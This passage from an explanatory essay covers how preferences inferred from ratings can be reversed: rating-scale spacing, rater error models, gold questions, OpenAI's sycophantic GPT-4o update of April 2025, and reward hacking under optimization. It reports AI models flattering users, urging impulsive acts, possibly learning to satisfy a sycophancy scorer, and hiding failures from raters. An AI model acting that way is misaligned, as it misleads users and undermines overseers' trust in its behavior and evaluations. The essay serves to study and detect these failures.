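δ is also 1 whether a missing feature is ten times as strongly related to both price and ratings as the recorded one or only a tenth as strongly, so it is easy to misread a δ of 1 as meaning that the missing features matter as much as the recorded ones. Masten and Poirier point to other methods, including one by Cinelli and Hazlett, that measure the relationship between the missing features and the feature of interest more directly. Those methods have the same threshold for an estimate of zero as for a change of sign. No method of this kind can establish whether the missing feature exists,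 so a fragile sign may still be right.

### The spacing of a rating scale

Researchers who average people's ratings usually number the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes equal steps between them. That assumption is part of their model of human behavior. Bond and Lang (2014) warned in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that a different spacing can reverse the ranking of two groups by average happiness.

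Let F(k) be the share of people who give answer k or a lower one, and let g_k be the gap between answer k and the next answer up. With K possible answers, the difference between the averages of A and B is

$$\text{average}_A - \text{average}_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\,\big(F_B(k) - F_A(k)\big)$$

Because every gap is positive, no spacing of the answers can reverse the result if all the differences in brackets have the same sign. If their signs differ, a researcher can reverse the result by sufficiently widening a gap whose difference has the opposite sign from the result. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) extends this test to regressions with several explanatory variables.

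Suppose diners rate two dishes as follows:

| Dish | Bad (1) | Fine (2) | Delicious (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.20 |
| Salad | 10% | 65% | 25% | 2.15 |

More people call the curry bad than call the salad bad, but more also call it delicious. If g₁ is the step from bad to fine and g₂ is the step from fine to delicious, curry's lead over salad is −0.20g₁ + 0.25g₂. Curry leads by 0.05g if both steps equal g, and salad leads if g₁ is more than 1.25 times g₂.

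Kaiser and Vendrik found the same pattern in American surveys from 1973 to 2006. As national income per person rose, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. If the three answers are equally spaced, average happiness fell slightly as income rose, but the fall was not statistically significant. Average happiness would have risen if the gap between the bottom two answers were more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two, though no spacing could make a rise statistically significant.

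Bond and Lang go further, because each answer covers a range of feelings. In one of their examples, 20% of group A are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy, while the figures for group B are 19%, 53% and 28%. B is ahead however the three answers are spaced. But when Bond and Lang fitted a logistic curve to each group, B had both a higher average and a wider spread, so its unhappiest members were unhappier than A's. Stretching the bottom of the scale far enough therefore makes A happier on average. They prove that, for the usual families of curves, such a reversal is possible whenever the two estimated spreads differ, which they almost always do. The published version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), reports reversals of standard results in nine areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible.

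Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this second kind highly speculative, because the answers contain no information about how people differ within a category. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, provide some evidence for this view. They measured life satisfaction on both a stepped and a continuous scale and got nearly identical regression results.

To find out which spacings are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to arrange the answers to a life-satisfaction question along a line, so that the distances matched what they had meant. They scored each arrangement from 0 (equal gaps) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole range). Average scores were between 0.15 and 0.20. A score of only 0.11 is enough to put salad ahead of curry, so the original ranking is fragile, while reversing the American income result requires 0.36. The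 comparison is rough, because the survey used an 11-point scale and people seem to space the answers less evenly when there are only three.

The researchers then re-estimated 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of them could change sign under some spacing, but only about 25% could do so under a spacing as uneven as the average respondent's. Of the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on and that were significant at the 5% level, almost none could change sign with spacing that uneven.

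The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Even modest departures from equal spacing could substantially change the estimate of how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. A system that relied on such ratings could correctly infer that a person wants both job security and higher pay, but choose the wrong job for her because it misjudged how much she values one relative to the other.

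## What new evidence would reveal a reversed preference?

To catch a mistake that all the raters share, a team needs evidence from outside its existing data. The easiest kind to collect is an anchor comparison, a question whose right answer the team already knows. For example, a canteen could ask diners whether they would rather eat curry cooked today or curry cooked last week.

Anchors matter because agreement among raters can show how reliable they are without showing whether they tend to be right or wrong. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the patients' true responses are unknown. Their model became the standard way to combine labels from many people. It assumes that the observers' answers are independent of each other given the truth, as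 *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use a version with two possible answers, both equally common. Rater i is right with probability (1 + θᵢ)/2, so θ is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Let C₁₂ be the share of questions on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. It equals θ₁θ₂, and with three raters

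$$\theta_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

Suppose the first two raters agree on 68% of pairs of answers, and each agrees with the third on 62%. Then C₁₂ is 0.36 and the other two are 0.24, so θ₁² is 0.36 and θ₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. Two explanations fit:

| Rater | Accuracy, first explanation | Accuracy, second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |

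Two explanations can predict exactly the same data, like Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planners, even though every answer that the first counts as better is worse according to the second. Bonald and Combes rule out the second by assuming that average reliability is positive. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), Parisi, Strino and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources beat chance.

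That assumption amounts to a majority vote. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) simulated a learner that infers a reward function along with a trust score for each rater, and reverses the answers of raters whose score is negative. With three reliable raters and one who systematically preferred the worse option, the learner got the direction right in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who systematically preferred the worse option, it never got the direction right, because it trusted the three and reversed the reliable rater's answers. If a persuasive falsehood fools most raters, such a learner would likewise reverse the answers of the few who see through it.

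Independence among raters is just as important. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's method of estimating error rates cannot be used without it. Raters who share a misconception agree with each other just as accurate raters do. Parisi and colleagues show that a group pursuing its own target creates a second pattern of agreement in the data, and that their method still works if the group is small enough. They were considering a malicious cartel, but raters who all fall for flattery could have much the same effect.

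### How many anchors are enough?

Anchors can replace the assumption about the majority. Suppose a team uses 21 anchors, and raters answer each correctly 70% of the time. The majority of the answers misleads the team if 10 or fewer are right:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{21}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{21-k} \approx 0.026$$

The risk depends heavily on how accurate the raters are:

| Accuracy on each anchor | Chance that 5 anchors mislead | Chance that 21 anchors mislead |
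|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 17% |
| 70% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that mistakes on different anchors are independent. If all 21 contain the same trap, they are worth little more than one.

Companies that buy labels already use anchors, which they call gold or golden questions, mostly to catch careless workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so 21 would cover 441 labels. It also warns that workers can recognize gold questions that are repeated. For preference data, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred golden questions whose answers are certain and whose format and distribution match those of the other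 questions. Matching the distribution is hard when looking for reversals, because the comparisons most likely to fool raters are often those whose right answer is hardest to establish.

Routine quality control can also remove evidence of a reversal. For *SemStyle* (2018), an image-captioning project, workers had to get at least 70% of the known-answer questions right. The researchers revised or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong, and added new ones on which all three annotators had agreed. Revising or removing a question is sensible if the answer key is wrong, but when the correct answer is known for certain, most people getting it wrong is what a reversal looks like. Adding questions because annotators agreed on the answers can also put a shared mistake into the key.

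Anchors can also provide a starting point for Dawid and Skene's method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both language models, which is too few for the calculation above. The researchers started the fit from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were right more often than wrong.

### An anchor tests only the features that differ

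Suppose the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its truth, t, and its agreement with the user, a. The gap between two answers is then

$$r(A) - r(B) = w_t\,(t_A - t_B) + w_a\,(a_A - a_B)$$

If every anchor pairs a true answer with a false one that is equally agreeable, the second term is always zero. Raters would answer the same way whether w_a were +1 or −1, so no number of these anchors could reveal its sign. The team needs anchors whose answers differ in agreement as well as truth, such as a true correction paired with a false endorsement. These still don't isolate the sign of w_a, but they show whether truth outweighs agreement, which is usually what a developer needs to know.

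*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests reward models on 32 answers to each of many questions with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks, and assumes that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer. A reward model could do very well on this test and still overrate flattery in a conversation about someone's marriage. Some ChatGPT users have improvised a better way to test for flattery. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), they caught the chatbot flattering them by asking about things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing.

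### Measuring the preference another way

For many features, nobody knows in advance which sign the preference should have. A team can still measure the same preference by a method that relies on a different model of human behavior. If the two methods give different signs, at least one of the models is wrong.

| Measure | Main cost | What it assumes about people | What it can find only after release |
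|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes in price | Lost revenue | They don't treat price as a sign of quality | Reactions that develop as buyers get used to the prices |
| Random changes in ranking | Some users see worse results | They click on what they want | Effects of users learning to steer the algorithm |
| Surveys of considered preferences | People's time | They know what they want and understand the question | Regrets that come with long use |
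| Judgments repeated after the outcome | Delay | They can see the outcome and what caused it | Harms slower than the trial |
| Checks by experts | Expert hours | Users want what experts consider correct | Problems in uses the experts didn't foresee |
| Long holdouts | Running two versions for months | They return to what is good for them | Everything it measures |

Randomizing prices would correct the canteen economist's estimate, as a suitable tax would. But a diner who hasn't tried a dish may take a higher price as evidence that it is better, and if she expects enough extra quality for each euro, the estimate will again have the wrong sign. Randomizing rankings separates clicks due to an item's position from clicks due to its appeal, but it can't show whether people are glad they clicked.

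Surveys can reveal a reversed preference, as Milli and colleagues' survey did for political tweets, but a badly worded question can introduce a reversal of its own. In an experiment with 30 decision tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) found that a wording error in one task had apparently flipped people's answers, so that those who valued something less gave higher responses.

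In Liang and colleagues' experiment, asking raters again after they had seen the outcome revealed which shopping assistant was worse. This wouldn't expose an agent that hides its failures unless the user eventually sees them. Experts can find hidden failures by inspecting the work itself, so their checks are the most useful of these measures when ordinary raters lack time or skill.

An expert's forecast of how people will react is much weaker evidence than observing how they actually react. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how advice from a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions, and 82.3% predicted that it would push people with opposite initial leanings further apart. In the experiment, which had 1,500 participants, a chat brought these people's decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat.

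A long *holdout* keeps a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. It might have revealed much sooner that Amazon's pop-up ads were driving customers away. But it needs many users. If 80% of users normally return each month, a team needs roughly 25,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 79%. A holdout would also mislead a company whose product is a social trap, because people in the holdout would lack what their friends were using.

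### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several of these kinds of evidence before it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

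Several changes can each leave the inferred preference intact when tested separately but reverse it when combined. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 2 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.8 points. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 1.2 points. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4.

Before launching the new model, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations of personality and of skills such as math and coding generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused mainly on harm by malicious users. In a small randomized trial, users seemed to like the model. In hands-on tests, some experts worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but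 none of its deployment tests measured it.

OpenAI went with the trial results over the testers' unease and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

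The user trial was poorly suited to catching this error. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on the same model of human behavior as the new training signal, namely that people approve of what serves them well. If people approved of responses that served them badly, those responses would raise both the reward and the trial results. Only the expert testers' judgment didn't depend on this assumption, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch despite that judgment.

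OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer an early trial to users willing to give direct feedback, and give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI published no figures from the trial and couldn't say how much each change had contributed, so it is uncertain how much of this was a true reversal. Some people probably did want a warmer chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained that it had lost the older model's personality, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. For those users, a thumbs-up may have accurately reflected what they liked.

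### Do tests now catch such cases before release?

Evaluations can detect the failures they were designed for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the model that replaced it, where lower is better. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

But OpenAI had also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained that way may learn to satisfy the scorer, so a low score is weaker evidence than one from a test not used in training. The results from real traffic are more convincing, but if OpenAI judged both sets of answers the same way, any sycophancy its method missed would go uncounted in both. New tests also tend to appear only after the problems they measure. The August card described emotional dependency as hard to measure, and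 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test conversations for emotional reliance with an update that October.

User feedback, which contributed to the 2025 failure, remains unreliable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. The researchers point out that people may want to defer to the assistant, in which case their ratings reflect a real preference.

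Developers have not eliminated sycophancy either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

Their experiment also suggests that users don't always reward flattery. In the standard version of their chatbot, 62% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite, but they compared sycophantic answers with answers that didn't take the user's side. Approval may rise with sycophancy up to a point and then fall, so whether users in a trial prefer more or less sycophancy can depend on how sycophantic the model already is.

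### Trial optimization

A team can also optimize a little against the learned reward and see what happens to an independent measure, such as experts' grades. Shapira and colleagues proved a result that predicts the direction. Let u be any bounded measure of an answer, r the learned reward and λ the weight of the KL penalty. When training is light, which means that λ is large,

$$\text{change in average } u \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, r)$$

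where the covariance is over the original model's answers to a prompt. If answers with a higher reward tend to get worse grades from experts, light training will lower the average grade. The team doesn't have to train anything to find this out, because it can sample answers, score them both ways and calculate the covariance. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.1, it would need about 800 graded answers.

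The sign can change as training gets stronger. Suppose half of a model's answers are frank and have a reward of 1. The other half are flattering, and 19 in 20 of those have a reward of 0, but one in 20 is so charming that it has a reward of 6. The average for flattery is only 0.3, so the formula predicts that training will reduce it. The exact results are as follows:

| Training | Flattering answers |
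|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Light (λ = 10) | 48.5% |
| Stronger (λ = 2) | 54% |
| Strong (λ = 1) | 89% |

Strong training makes the few answers with the highest rewards more common, whatever the average reward is. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward has the same effect without training. In this example, keeping the best of 4 answers cuts flattery to 15%, but keeping the best of 64 raises it to 80%. A team should therefore test several strengths, including the one it plans to use.

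*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) applied a simple criterion of this kind to language models. The researchers used a reward model in place of human judges during training, and counted a trained model as "hacked" if its score from that reward model rose while its score from GPT-4, a separate judge, fell. GPT-4 is cheaper than a panel of experts, but it was also trained partly on human ratings and may reward the same superficial features. If both scores rise, the training may have worked, or both scores may reflect the same error. OpenAI would have faced the same ambiguity in April 2025 if it had used thumbs-up ratings as its second measure.
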